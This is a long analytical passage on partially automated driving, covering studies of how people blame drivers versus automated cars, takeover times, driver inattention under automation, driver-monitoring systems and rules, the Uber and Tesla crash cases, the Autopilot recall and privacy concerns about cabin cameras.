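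In the model, the vehicle's responsibility rating was 65 points lower than the driver's, and the manufacturer's was 56 points lower. Distraction increased the blame on Robyn by about 15 points when awareness and ability were held constant, though the lower end of the interval was barely above zero. Whether Robyn had chosen the distraction made no significant difference, and blame did not shift to the manufacturer when Robyn was less able to respond. Long distractions did not increase blame more than short ones, but the holiday daydream, which was meant to be a long distraction, lasted only "a few seconds" according to its published description.

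Robyn took most of the blame even when paying attention. The description doesn't give the time Robyn had to react, so participants may have assumed that anyone who was watching should have been able to respond. They also had little experience to draw on, since 201 of the 250 had never or rarely driven a partially automated car, and nobody told them what researchers know about lapses of attention. Beckers and colleagues leave open whether that information would change people's minds.

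### When the person and the system both make a mistake

The takeover request in Robyn's story could make the car seem to have worked as it should. *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2020) used stories without a takeover request. In these stories, a car with two drivers kills a pedestrian. The main driver steers, and the second driver is supposed to correct the main driver's errors. Either driver can be a person or a machine.

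In some stories, the main driver heads for the pedestrian and the second driver fails to swerve, so both make a mistake. In others, the main driver is on a safe course and the second driver swerves into the pedestrian. A preprint of the same work, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2018), in *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents*, gives the average ratings out of 100, which combine blame with causing the death. These come from the second study, with 779 US residents:

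| Who was driving and what went wrong | Person | Car or company |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone fails to swerve | 76 | 36 |
| Person drives, system fails to step in | 73 | 49 |
| System drives, person fails to step in | 70 | 60 |
| System alone fails to swerve | 33 | 76 |
| Person drives, system wrongly swerves | 24 | 78 |
| System drives, person wrongly swerves | 83 | 22 |

When only the system made a mistake, people blamed it about as much as they blamed a person who made the same mistake. But when both the system and the person supervising it failed, people blamed the supervisor almost as much as an ordinary driver (70 against 76), and blamed the system 16 points less than when it drove alone.

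Awad and Levine warn that jurors who think this way would put too little pressure on manufacturers to improve their designs. They compare this with the years before the 1960s, when American carmakers largely escaped liability for injuries to a car's occupants because people blamed crashes on driver error. They therefore suggest that national rules may be needed.

Later results from the same researchers weaken the warning. The person received about 17 points more blame than the machine in the first two studies, 11 points more when participants read something that looked like a newspaper article, and only 2.6 points more in a nationally representative sample of 2,000 Americans. The last difference is statistically reliable, and the person received more blame in 33 of 40 demographic groups, but the difference is far too small to suggest that juries would excuse manufacturers. It is safer to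 conclude that people blame both the person and the machine when both fail.

### Driverless cars, ambulances and remote staff

More recent experiments conflict on whether people blame machines differently from humans. *Who's to Blame?* (Meier, Wylie and Laham, 2025) found that people blamed whoever had broken a norm, with no difference between humans and machines. In its third study, the more people blamed one party, the less they blamed the other, regardless of which was human.

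Other studies have found harsher judgements of machines. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), a study of mock jurors and generative AI, contrasts Awad's result with an experiment by Franklin and colleagues in which participants blamed automated drivers more in every situation tested. Rachlinski and Wistrich (2022) found that judges regarded identical injuries as more serious when an automated vehicle caused them than when a human-driven one did.

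These findings can both be true because the studies made different comparisons. Awad and Levine compared a person and a machine that both failed in the same crash, whereas Rachlinski and Wistrich compared similar crashes with different kinds of driver. A juror could be harsher on a driverless taxi than on a human taxi driver and still blame a supervising driver more than the system in a partially automated car.

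People still place some blame on a car's occupants when the car drives itself. In the table, the occupant of a fully automated car scored 33, but the maker of an ordinary car scored a similar 36, so participants may give some blame to anyone the experimenter asks about. Zhai's *Not in Control, but Liable?* offers a better comparison. People in China and South Korea held occupants of driverless cars and robotaxis more responsible than passengers in conventional taxis. They expected the occupants to have foreseen what could happen when using a driverless car, though they didn't think the occupants had more control.

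A professional role may have a stronger effect. Yamazoe and Yamaguchi (2026), in *Acceptance and Responsibility Attribution Toward Autonomous Ambulances Across Driving Conditions*, surveyed 34 staff at a Japanese fire station about a self-driving ambulance whose crew would not need to touch the wheel or pedals. Asked who would be most responsible for a crash on a routine trip, 21 chose the crew, 8 the system or its manufacturer, and 5 the fire department. For an emergency trip, 19 chose the crew. Those who chose the crew both times gave it about 85% of the responsibility.

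The respondents were judging their own profession, and some may have imagined a crew that could still override the system. The questions about routine trips always came first, so respondents may have repeated those answers later. Still, one respondent would leave the system switched off if drivers might have to answer for crashes that happen while it is driving.

Researchers appear to have paid much less attention to remote staff. For example, a remote assistant might approve a path round a parked van seconds before a child runs out from behind it. That decision would contribute to the crash, but the assistant had no brake pedal. People might blame the assistant as they blame Robyn, or they might hardly think of someone they can't see. Experimenters could test this by varying what the assistant's screen showed and how long the assistant had to reply.

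### The wish to punish a machine

Blaming an automated system leaves open how to punish it or get compensation from it. Lima, Cha and colleagues (2021), in *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems*, asked 3,315 US residents about harm caused by an AI program, a robot or a human. On a scale from 0 to 3, the wish to punish averaged 1.42 for the automated systems and 2.41 for the humans. Participants generally doubted that punishing a system would deter it or give it what it deserved. They also opposed letting it own assets, which it would need to pay compensation.

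The stories were about medicine and war, so the results may not apply to cars. They fit what the philosopher John Danaher calls a retribution gap, in which people want to punish a wrongdoer but there is no suitable one. After a crash, a driver is a much easier target than software, but Lima and colleagues did not test whether people redirect their anger from software to the driver.

Participants were more hopeful that an automated system could learn from its wrongdoing. An order to correct the whole fleet's software would therefore serve one aim they believed punishment could achieve. It would also do more to protect pedestrians than a fine that left the software unchanged.

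### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses "moral crumple zone" for a person who had little control over an automated system but takes the blame when it fails, which protects the system and the company behind it.

Partial automation could easily leave drivers taking the blame for design faults. The company designs a system that drives well enough that supervising it is boring, then requires the driver to watch it constantly and correct rare errors within seconds. If the driver fails, the company can cite the manual. The driver officially counts as a safety measure, even if few people could do the job. Every crash then looks like the driver's lapse, so the company has less reason to improve the design.

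One reply is that many of these drivers did something wrong. Beckers and colleagues found that participants often explained their ratings by saying that the driver chose to use the system, knew it needed supervision, and didn't supervise it. On this view, drivers who can no longer react in time are still responsible if they could have chosen differently earlier. Someone who picks up a phone at motorway speed may be unable to react two seconds later, but is still to blame, just as drunk drivers aren't excused for having slow reflexes.

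This reply works well for the podcast and the news but is weak for the daydream, because nobody decides to stop concentrating at a particular moment, and drivers may not notice that they have. Switching the system on counts as accepting that risk only if drivers knew how hard supervision would be. A company that has watched thousands of drivers use its system is in a much better position to know this, so any responsibility that drivers bear because of foresight also falls on the company.

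The two arguments are compatible, since a driver's recklessness does not make a badly designed system safer. The crumple zone becomes unjust when the driver is blamed for more than they could have prevented, or when blaming the driver ends the investigation.

### A prosecution in Arizona and a verdict in Florida

In March 2018, an Uber test vehicle killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An employee was in the driving seat to supervise the system. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that this safety driver had been looking at a phone, and that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force. It also criticised Uber for assessing safety poorly, supervising its drivers ineffectively and doing too little to prevent complacency. Uber had reduced the crew from two people to one, and the car's factory-fitted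 emergency braking was off while Uber's system was driving.

A county prosecutor decided in 2019 not to charge Uber. In 2020, a grand jury charged the safety driver with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment in 2023, and the court sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

The only person convicted was the one closest to the crash, which makes the result look like a moral crumple zone, although she had a working brake and, according to investigators, enough time to use it. The stronger criticism is that nobody at the company faced a comparable penalty for a job designed so that one person's inattention could be fatal. Criminal law made this hard to correct because courts decide whether a particular defendant committed an offence and do not divide responsibility among everyone involved.

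A civil jury can divide blame between a driver and a carmaker. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, using Autopilot, Tesla's partial automation system. According to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026), he bent down to look for a dropped phone, went through an intersection at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon and severely injured Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside the SUV. Tesla argued that McGee had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the car's speed control.

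In August 2025, the jury found McGee, the driver, 67% responsible and Tesla 33% responsible. Tesla's share of the compensation was $42.6 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages. The jurors blamed the driver about twice as much as the company, as the experiments would suggest, but still assigned Tesla substantial blame.

In February 2026, the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict against Tesla, saying the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla then appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that the punitive award has no legal basis because the jury found the driver primarily responsible. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that three state attorneys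 general also want the court to reverse the judgment, or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation.

The victims' side replied in September that the jury had heard enough evidence to conclude that Autopilot was defective and that McGee was misled about its safety (Curley, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*, 2026). In November, Tesla again blamed the driver's recklessness (Curley, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*, 2026), and the appeal was still pending.

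One verdict cannot show how juries generally behave. In 2023, two California juries found for Tesla in cases where the plaintiffs blamed Autopilot for a crash, and companies settle many other cases before trial.

### What a short story leaves out

The Florida jurors spent weeks on matters that a vignette covers in a sentence or omits, such as how Tesla had described Autopilot and what the car's data showed. They heard lawyers contest the facts and had to reach a decision together, whereas a participant in an experiment accepts the statement that the driver failed to take over and records a judgment alone on a slider. Awad and Levine acknowledge that emotional details, opinion pieces and community leaders will also influence reactions to real crashes.

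The form of the question also matters. *The Double Standard of Ownership*, a paper on how people blame those in charge and those under them, notes that rating two parties side by side may prompt people to compare them. Someone asked only about the manufacturer might blame it more than someone asked to rate both parties. A blame rating of 60 out of 100 also doesn't mean a party should pay 60% of the damages, so experimenters who want to predict verdicts should ask people to allocate fault and money.

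Even a perfect prediction of whom people will blame would not show who deserves the blame. If nearly everyone blames a driver who had half a second to react, a fair investigator may still have to disagree.

### Matching responsibility to the ability to intervene

*Understanding and Formalizing Accountability for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Kacianka and Pretschner, 2018) proposes a formal rule for machines such as robots and vehicles. A person or company is responsible for a component if, and only if, they are informed about it and can take some action that could correct it. The model treats having built the component as a separate matter. The rule closely matches two of Sterz and colleagues' conditions for effective oversight, epistemic access and causal power.

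Kacianka and Pretschner apply it to an example based on the Tempe crash, and assume that the safety driver "could always intervene and stop the car". Their analysis depends largely on that assumption. A driver can intervene by braking only if they can recognise the danger and press the pedal in time. At 62 miles an hour, a car covers about 28 metres every second, so if the driver needs three seconds to look up, understand the scene and brake, the car travels more than 80 metres before it begins to slow.

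Responsibility should therefore depend on a person's real ability to intervene, given the time available and the attention a normal person can sustain. Before approval, a company that relies on a human supervisor should have to show that ordinary users, not just its own test drivers, can supervise the system. If they can't, the company should change the design or take responsibility for the failures the supervisor was supposed to catch. Drivers would still be responsible for avoidable choices, such as picking up a phone or covering the cabin camera.

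To apply this after a crash, investigators need records of when the system detected the hazard, when it issued a takeover request, and whether the driver was watching. For a remote assistant, they need the images that reached the screen and the delay on the link. An automation recorder that logs only whether the system was on would show who was nominally in charge, a factor to which people already tend to give too much weight.

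Investigators should publish how long the supervisor had to respond and how long attentive people usually need in that situation. Participants in Robyn's case recognised that distraction had made the driver less able to respond but still blamed the driver, so publishing these figures may not change public opinion. It would at least let a court or regulator distinguish a driver who ignored a warning for ten seconds from one who had too little time to respond.

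## Whether drivers can stay engaged while supervising

People tend to blame a driver who fails to step in when partial automation makes a mistake. That is fair only if ordinary drivers can keep watching a system when they hardly ever have to step in. Psychologists doubted that people could do this long before cars could steer themselves, and studies of drivers on real roads mostly support that doubt.

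### Why attention drifts from a reliable system

During the Second World War, radar operators missed signals late in a watch that they would have noticed at the start. The British psychologist Norman Mackworth imitated their job in a laboratory. His volunteers watched a pointer tick round a blank dial for two hours and were asked to press a key whenever it made a double jump. They missed noticeably more double jumps after the first half-hour. The double jumps came several times in each half-hour, whereas a driver may use good partial automation for weeks without seeing a dangerous mistake.

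Drivers also come to trust the system as they use it. Suppose it makes one dangerous mistake every 5,000 miles on average. A driver has about an 82% chance of seeing no such mistakes in the first 1,000 miles, and a driver who has seen none can't tell this system from one that never fails. It is understandable that drivers relax after 1,000 good miles, but that experience is misleading because it is too short to show how often the system fails.

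A driver who looks away also loses situation awareness, the knowledge of what is nearby, what it is doing and what it will probably do next. On looking up, the driver sees the road at once but does not immediately know, for example, that a van behind has started to overtake.

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that designers leave people the tasks that could not be automated, while automation takes away the practice people need to do them. Buyers may be asking for vehicles with the same problem. In Stewart's *Acceptance of Self-Driving Vehicles in the United States* (2026), 403 Americans chose between packages of features for a self-driving vehicle, and the most popular level of reliability was one human intervention in five years. That would be excellent if the vehicle could stop safely by itself, but an owner who had to intervene only once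 in five years could not be relied on to be ready.

### How long it takes to resume driving

Researchers usually measure takeover time in a simulator. The car drives itself while the participant reads or plays a game, then a takeover request sounds, and the researchers time how long the participant takes to brake or steer. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues pooled 129 studies of takeover time in 2019. The average was about 2.7 seconds, but averages in individual experiments ranged from under one second to nearly 20. Drivers were slower if they were holding a phone or tablet, and quicker if the situation was urgent or they had already practised a takeover.

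Some drivers also take much longer than average to resume control. When Eriksson and Stanton (2017) asked 26 drivers to take over in their own time, with no emergency, some needed two seconds and others more than 20. Drivers who react faster don't necessarily react better. Gold and colleagues (2013) found that drivers with five seconds' warning acted sooner than drivers with seven, but braked more and checked their mirrors less. Merat and colleagues (2014) found that drivers could need 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again.

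At a motorway speed of 130 km/h, a car travels about 72 metres during a two-second glance at a phone and about 361 metres during a ten-second takeover period. If a stationary car comes into view 150 metres ahead on a dry road, an attentive driver who reacts within a second and brakes hard needs about 118 metres and stops in time. A driver who looks down for two seconds just as the car appears has only 78 metres left after looking up and, with the same reaction time and braking, hits it at about 90 km/h.

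UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping at up to 130 km/h, normally requires the system to keep driving for at least ten seconds after a takeover request before it begins to stop the car. This works when the system can plan the handover, such as at the end of a motorway. A stationary car 150 metres ahead leaves too little time for a handover, so the system must be able to brake for it by itself.

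Partial automation does not give the driver a set warning period before they must take over. If the system fails to detect a stationary car, it issues no takeover request, and the driver has to notice both the car and the system's failure to slow down. Simulator studies that begin with a loud warning therefore make supervising look easier than it is.

### A month with partial automation

Simulator sessions are too short for habits to form. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, worked with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's AgeLab to film volunteers who drove a borrowed car for about a month.

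The first of these studies included 10 people who drove a Volvo S90 with Pilot Assist, a partial automation system. According to IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020), the drivers were more than three times as likely to show signs of disengagement after a month of using the system as at the start, and 17 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel. IIHS corrected these figures after finding errors in how researchers had coded the video. It had all the Volvo footage recoded and dropped 10 drivers of another car whose data had not gone through the same checks. The sample is very small, and a rate can easily grow 17-fold if it starts close to zero.

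IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) describes two larger studies that followed. In one, 29 people drove a Volvo S90 for four weeks each. Volvo updated the software twice during the three-year study, so the researchers compared three groups. All three ate, groomed themselves and used electronics more often with Pilot Assist on than without it. The first two groups became more distracted in the second half of the month. The third group, which had improved attention reminders, did not, but it was distracted for more than 30% of its time with the system throughout the month. This group also included only people who drove a lot on highways, so it is impossible to tell whether the new reminders had any effect.

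The other study followed 14 people who were new to partial automation as they drove a Tesla Model 3 for a month. They covered just over 12,000 miles with Autopilot on and triggered 3,858 attention warnings, about one every three miles. They usually silenced the first reminder within about three seconds by nudging the wheel. In 72 cases they responded too slowly and the warnings escalated, 16 times to a lockout, which disables Autopilot for the rest of the trip. One driver accounted for 12 of the 16 lockouts, so a group average would have obscured the driver of most concern.

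From the first week to the fourth, first reminders per 1,000 miles rose by 26%, while escalations fell by 64%. Video showed that drivers had learned the timing of the reminders. Around each one, they looked away, took both hands off the wheel and did other things more often than before, and they let go of the wheel sooner afterward. A company that published only the fall in escalations could claim that its drivers were becoming more careful.

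IIHS accepts that the effect on safety is hard to measure. Long lapses of attention are more dangerous than short ones, and these drivers may have traded some long lapses for many short ones. The samples are also too small to estimate crash risk. But the drivers knew that cameras were filming them, and it seems unlikely that they would have behaved better if they hadn't been filmed.

### What Tesla drivers say they do

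Researchers at Delft University of Technology interviewed more experienced users about their habits. *Meaningful human control of partially automated driving systems* (Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues, 2025) analysed 99 of the 103 interviews with people who used Autopilot and Full Self-Driving Beta, a test version of Tesla's system for city streets as well as highways. The interviews lasted 78 minutes on average.

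"Meaningful human control" is a theory about when people can still answer for what an automated system does. Its first condition, tracking, requires the system to respond to the relevant people's reasons, which the researchers interpreted as drivers' and manufacturers' expectations of safety. Its second condition, tracing, requires at least one person to understand the system and accept moral responsibility for it. Tesla assigns this role to the driver, so the researchers checked whether drivers kept their hands on the wheel, stayed alert, were ready to intervene and accepted responsibility.

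In more than 80% of the comments about blind-spot monitoring and lane keeping, drivers said the features worked as intended and made them feel safe. Drivers were more divided over emergency braking and collision warnings. One said the system had stopped the car for a vehicle the driver had not seen. Another said it would have driven straight over a piece of wood at highway speed, and others complained of "phantom braking", in which the car brakes when nothing is in the way.

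Thirty-nine people mentioned driving with both hands on the wheel, and 13 mentioned using one. These numbers count only people who brought up the subject, so they don't measure how common either habit is among all drivers. Some admitted to satisfying the sensor without following the rule. One relied on the weight of a resting hand, and another kept both hands below the wheel and jiggled it whenever a prompt appeared. Many said they were less alert with Autopilot than with Full Self-Driving Beta. One described being "hyper aware" with the Beta, and another was more relaxed with Autopilot because it had made fewer mistakes.

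If that pattern is general, improving a system can make it more dangerous for a while. As an invented example, suppose a poor system makes ten dangerous mistakes over a given distance and a wary driver catches 90% of them, leaving one uncaught. A better system makes only five, but its relaxed driver catches 70%, leaving 1.5 uncaught. A company that measures only how often its software fails could miss this increase in danger.

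Several drivers said automation made them more attentive because, without constant small steering corrections to make, they could look further ahead and check all their mirrors. This is plausible for some people, particularly on long, tiring drives. However, drivers are bad at noticing their own lapses, and the researchers found participants largely through Tesla groups on social media. Tesla had also chosen Beta users partly by their safety scores. The interviews therefore probably understate how much ordinary drivers' attention drifts.

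Nineteen people said they accepted responsibility for the car, and some expected to lose in court if they blamed Autopilot. That satisfies part of the tracing condition. But a driver who sincerely accepts responsibility can still be looking at the scenery when the car ahead stops, so Sterz and colleagues' condition of self-control is a better test of a supervisor than willingness to take the blame.

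Supervisors may also have to judge whether the system has made a mistake. In *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025) asked 18 experts about an automated vehicle stuck behind a slow cyclist on a road whose markings forbid overtaking. The experts put safety first but were flexible about obeying the markings. A driver who feels the car begin to cross the line has perhaps a second to decide whether this is a sensible exception or an error.

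### Spotting errors in a video

Stewart tested whether people can detect a system's errors in reading road signs when that is their only task. Sixty-two American drivers watched four videos, less than 16 minutes in total, of what they believed was a real system reading signs. A yellow box marked each sign the system had found, and a picture beside it showed how the system had read the sign. Participants had to press the space bar whenever the system missed or misread a sign that mattered to the car. Stewart had planted seven of these errors.

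On average, people caught fewer than 15% of the errors. Telling them that the system was very reliable, or that it probably had bugs, made no significant difference. The spacing of the errors did not affect accuracy either, but it did affect how often people pressed the key. When the errors were spread out, participants reported 23 errors on average, compared with 6.5 when most were clustered near the end. The first group therefore raised many false alarms while still missing most of the real errors.

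Stewart concludes that human oversight of self-driving vehicles is ineffective, but the experiment is too unlike driving to prove this. Participants sat at home in front of a browser, with no steering wheel or brake, and faced no risk. The study had no comparison group to show how many errors a highly motivated viewer would find, and some participants may have been unsure which signs counted. A misread caution sign is also much harder to notice than a car drifting towards a wall. The result is better evidence for a narrower claim, that drivers won't reliably notice when the software has misidentified something until the car does something odd. A display of what the system detects, which several of the Delft interviewees liked, may therefore reassure drivers without making them good at catching the system's mistakes.

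### How a car checks on its driver

Driver monitoring is meant to counter this drift. It works in stages, and each stage can fail separately.

1. **Sensing.** The older method is a torque sensor in the steering column, which detects a slight twist of the wheel. Some cars have a wheel that senses touch instead. A gaze-tracking system uses a camera near the dashboard, with infrared light so that it works at night, to estimate where the driver's head and eyes are pointing and whether the eyelids are open.
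2. **Applying a threshold.** Software starts a timer when the hands leave the wheel or the eyes leave the road. It must allow for mirrors and the speedometer. A good system also adds up short glances, because someone who looks at a phone for two seconds out of every three may never trigger a three-second limit.
3. **Warning.** A message or light usually comes first, followed by a sound, and sometimes a vibrating seat or a short jab of the brakes.
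4. **Slowing and stopping.** If the driver still doesn't respond, the car turns on its hazard lights and slows down. Many systems stop in the lane, which is safer than continuing without a driver but risky on a fast road. Moving to the hard shoulder would be better, but it requires a system that can change lanes without supervision.
5. **Locking out.** The car refuses to switch the system back on for the rest of the trip, or for longer after repeated offences.

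Locking inattentive drivers out of the system is a strong deterrent for those who like using it. If a driver is asleep, though, the car has to stop before the lockout starts, because otherwise nobody would be controlling it.

### False alarms, misses and tricks

The Tesla that IIHS's volunteers drove relied entirely on steering torque to monitor the driver. About half of its warnings came when the driver had at least one hand on the wheel but wasn't turning it enough. These were false alarms about hands, but some of those drivers may not have been watching the road. Although torque is related to attention, drivers can easily produce it without paying attention, so the sensor could also miss someone who was reading a message while tugging the wheel with one hand.

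People can fool a check for hands on the wheel without sitting in the driver's seat. Some owners hung weights on the wheel, and in 2018 the US regulator ordered a company to stop selling a device made for this purpose. In 2021, engineers at the magazine Consumer Reports used a weight to make a Tesla drive round a test track with the driver's seat empty.

Gaze tracking is much harder to fool with a weight, but a driver can cover the lens, and sunglasses, low sun or an unusual seating position may confuse it. Designers also have to choose how sensitive it should be. Suppose the software checks the driver every ten seconds, or 360 times an hour, and the driver is inattentive during 18 of those checks. If it catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 2% of the rest, the driver gets about 16 correct warnings and 7 false ones an hour. A more lenient setting that catches 70% and wrongly flags 0.5% reduces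 the false warnings to about two an hour, but raises the misses from about two to five. An annoyed driver may switch the whole system off, so the strictest setting isn't always the safest.

More data might improve both figures. National Law Review's *NHTSA Initiates the Process for a Contextual Driver Monitoring System Study* (2026) describes the US regulator's plan to test "contextual" monitoring, which also uses heart rate, the car's motion, and whether the driver has glanced at the hazards. In the planned study, 48 people will each make four ten-minute drives in a simulator while reading strings of numbers aloud from a tablet, with a possible collision in the last drive. They will then rate how useful and how annoying the monitoring was. Ten minutes may be enough to test whether the warnings are well timed, but the IIHS results suggest that the important changes take weeks.

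Even perfect gaze tracking has a limit, because people can watch the road without realizing they need to act. Victor and colleagues (2018), several of whom worked for Volvo, had 76 people supervise a very reliable system on a test track for about half an hour. Reminders kept their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. Then the system failed to respond to an object in the car's path, either a stationary car or a large bag. 21 people (28%) hit the object even though they were looking at it, so a camera would have rated them as attentive until impact. Many had apparently expected the car to deal with it.

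### What three sets of rules require

Three organisations have written detailed requirements for monitoring drivers. UN Regulation 171, in force since 2024, sets conditions for approving partial automation in Europe and many other countries, though not in the United States. Euro NCAP, a consumer testing body that European governments and motoring clubs support, awards points for driver monitoring in its safety ratings of new cars. IIHS separately rates the safeguards in partial automation systems.

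| | UN Regulation 171 | Euro NCAP (2026) | IIHS safeguard rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Condition of approval | Voluntary points | Voluntary rating |
| What the car monitors | Eyes and hands | Eyes and head, using a direct sensor | Eyes and hands |
| Looking away | Warning after five seconds at the latest | Warning after one look of about three seconds, or about ten seconds of short looks in half a minute | Visual and audible alerts that escalate quickly |
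| No response | Stronger warnings, then a controlled stop | Credit for stepping in when the driver is unresponsive | Slow the car, alert the manufacturer, lock the driver out |

A car at 130 km/h travels about 181 metres in five seconds and 108 metres in three. Under the UN's five-second limit, a driver who looked away just as the stationary car in the earlier example appeared could hit it before getting any warning. Under Euro NCAP's three-second limit, the warning would come about 40 metres before the car, which is also too late to stop. No threshold that drivers would tolerate can deal with a hazard that appears just as they look away. Thresholds can only make long glances away from the road less common, so automatic emergency braking has to deal with the remaining cases.

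IIHS's *automation safeguards test and rating protocol V1* states the aim of keeping drivers' eyes on the road and their hands either on the wheel or ready to grab it, so it permits hands-free driving. UN Regulation 171 originally required hands on the wheel, but later amendments allow hands-free driving on motorways if the system monitors the driver's eyes.

IIHS's ratings also cover more than driver monitoring. According to PropertyCasualty360's *Most partially automated vehicles lack proper safeguards, IIHS reports* (2024), to earn a good rating a system must involve the driver in automatic lane changes, and it must not work if the driver isn't wearing a seat belt or has switched off emergency braking. Some of these rules keep the driver active instead of only checking on them afterwards, which better fits the psychology of attention.

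IIHS's *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* (2024) rates one of 14 systems acceptable, two marginal, 11 poor and none good. PropertyCasualty360 reports that Lexus's Teammate was rated acceptable and that General Motors' Super Cruise and one Nissan system were marginal, while the poor systems included Ford's BlueCruise and Tesla's Autopilot and Full Self-Driving Beta. Automotive Fleet notes that at least one system did well in each category, so carmakers already had the technology to fix most of the weaknesses. The ratings assess safeguards, so a poor rating does not show that a system's users crash more often.

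### The Autopilot recall

NHTSA, the US regulator, began investigating Autopilot in 2021 after Teslas using driver assistance hit parked emergency vehicles. In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars, nearly all those it had sold in the United States. The stated defect was that Autopilot's controls might not be enough to prevent drivers from misusing it. Tesla did not agree with NHTSA's analysis but sent out a software update over the internet. It made the visual warnings more prominent, added checks when drivers used the steering feature off the highway, and suspended the feature for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention.

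The recall treated drivers' inattention as a fault in the product. This is a significant change from telling drivers to read the manual, because the manufacturer had to design for a foreseeable human weakness.

NHTSA closed its investigation of Tesla's Autopilot in April 2024 after reviewing 956 crashes. In 211 of them, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to respond to. Where there was enough data to tell, the hazard was often visible for at least five seconds before the crash. NHTSA also identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse apparently played a part. It concluded that Autopilot's driver monitoring was too weak for a system that drivers could use so freely.

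NHTSA opened a second inquiry the same day into whether the recall had worked. Cars with the new software had also crashed, and owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it. Consumer Reports had already found in tests that drivers could still use Autopilot with the cabin camera covered. Automotive Fleet notes that the two Tesla systems in the IIHS ratings ran software from before the recall, so the ratings don't measure the update's effect.

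Crash counts alone would not settle the question either, because Tesla drivers cover very large distances and some will crash with any software. NHTSA would need to know how much drivers looked away before and after the update. Cars with a cabin camera could measure that directly, so a regulator could reasonably require the measurement after a recall like this.

### Hands-free and "supervised" systems in 2026

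General Motors and Ford now sell hands-free systems that work on mapped highways and use a camera to check where the driver is looking. Ford's system, BlueCruise, has been legal on many British motorways since 2023. Tesla's system, by contrast, works on almost any road. The company renamed it "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" in 2024.

Camera monitoring did not prevent two fatal crashes in early 2024, when Ford cars using BlueCruise hit stationary vehicles at night in San Antonio and Philadelphia. NHTSA's investigation found that when a car was traveling above 62 miles an hour, the system ignored some stationary objects to avoid braking for things that weren't there. Leaving these hazards to the driver can be sensible only if drivers know about it and are watching, and few people would guess that their car might ignore a parked vehicle at highway speed.

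Tesla's name "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" is more accurate than "Full Self-Driving" alone, but it still implies both that the car drives itself and that the driver must watch it. In December 2025, California's motor vehicle department adopted a judge's finding that Tesla had marketed its systems misleadingly. That month, Elon Musk said the latest version would let drivers text in some traffic conditions, although most American states ban texting while driving. NHTSA had opened an investigation in October into cars that ran red lights or drove into oncoming lanes while using the system. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act allows ministers to reserve certain marketing terms for vehicles that drive themselves, which should prevent some of this confusion.

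The United States has no federal standard for driver monitoring. Congress told NHTSA in 2021 to require technology to prevent drunk and impaired driving, and National Law Review reports that the agency had not done so by June 2026. The European Union has required a distraction warning in all new cars since July 2026, whether or not they have partial automation.

Whether partial automation improves safety is still disputed, even within IIHS. IIHS's web page *partial automation safeguards* calls the technology a convenience feature and finds no evidence that it makes driving safer. Motor1's *The IIHS Tells Us Which Driver Aids Actually Work* reports that some driver-assistance systems may increase distraction. But in July 2026, IIHS's president, David Harkey, told a Washington radio station that such systems "can also have a positive safety benefit", though he worried that they encourage distraction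 (WTOP News' *New driver-assist, self-driving tech promising, but complete safety data still years out* (2026)). These positions are compatible if Harkey meant a possible benefit that crash data has yet to show. He was more definite about automatic emergency braking, which needs no supervision, calling it one of the most effective safety features.

### Objections to a camera in the cabin

Gaze tracking needs a camera pointed at the driver's face, and most respondents to the RoAD survey opposed video of the interior. Drivers may object because the camera can record an argument, a child or a medical episode, and because its owner may later want to use the footage for something else. In 2023, Reuters reported that Tesla employees had shared private images from customers' cars, including views inside their garages. Most of these images seem to have come from cameras outside the cabin, but the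 report is unlikely to make drivers more willing to accept a camera inside it.

Li, Yu and Yang (2026), in *Privacy Perceptions in Sensor-Powered Smart Vehicle Cabins*, interviewed 18 people for about 100 minutes each about sensors in their own cars, rental cars and taxis. Participants recognised the safety benefits. Their concerns depended heavily on who else was involved, including fellow travellers, the car's owner and the next person to rent it. Some said they would hide their phone screens or hold back in conversation. Owners also cared about the data's accuracy, which matters if a false record of drowsiness could reach an insurer. All participants were aged 22 to 34, and most had learned about driving in China and Canada, so older drivers elsewhere may see things differently.

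Li and colleagues cite earlier research in which drivers regarded the cabin as a private space but would share some data in return for a benefit such as safety. This suggests that people object less to a computer checking their eyes than to somebody keeping the pictures. European law on distraction warnings reflects that distinction by requiring the system to process its data inside the car, delete it immediately and give no third party access to it.

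If the car deleted its monitoring data immediately, crash investigators would have none to examine. As a compromise, it could keep only the monitor's conclusions and warnings. Those from the 30 seconds before a crash should be enough, and only investigators should have access to them. The monitoring camera should also be physically separate from any camera used for video calls, so that drivers can cover the video-call camera without disabling the monitoring. Anyone who borrows or rents the car should be able to find out what the monitoring camera does, since they never agreed to the owner's settings.

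### Better monitoring or no supervisor

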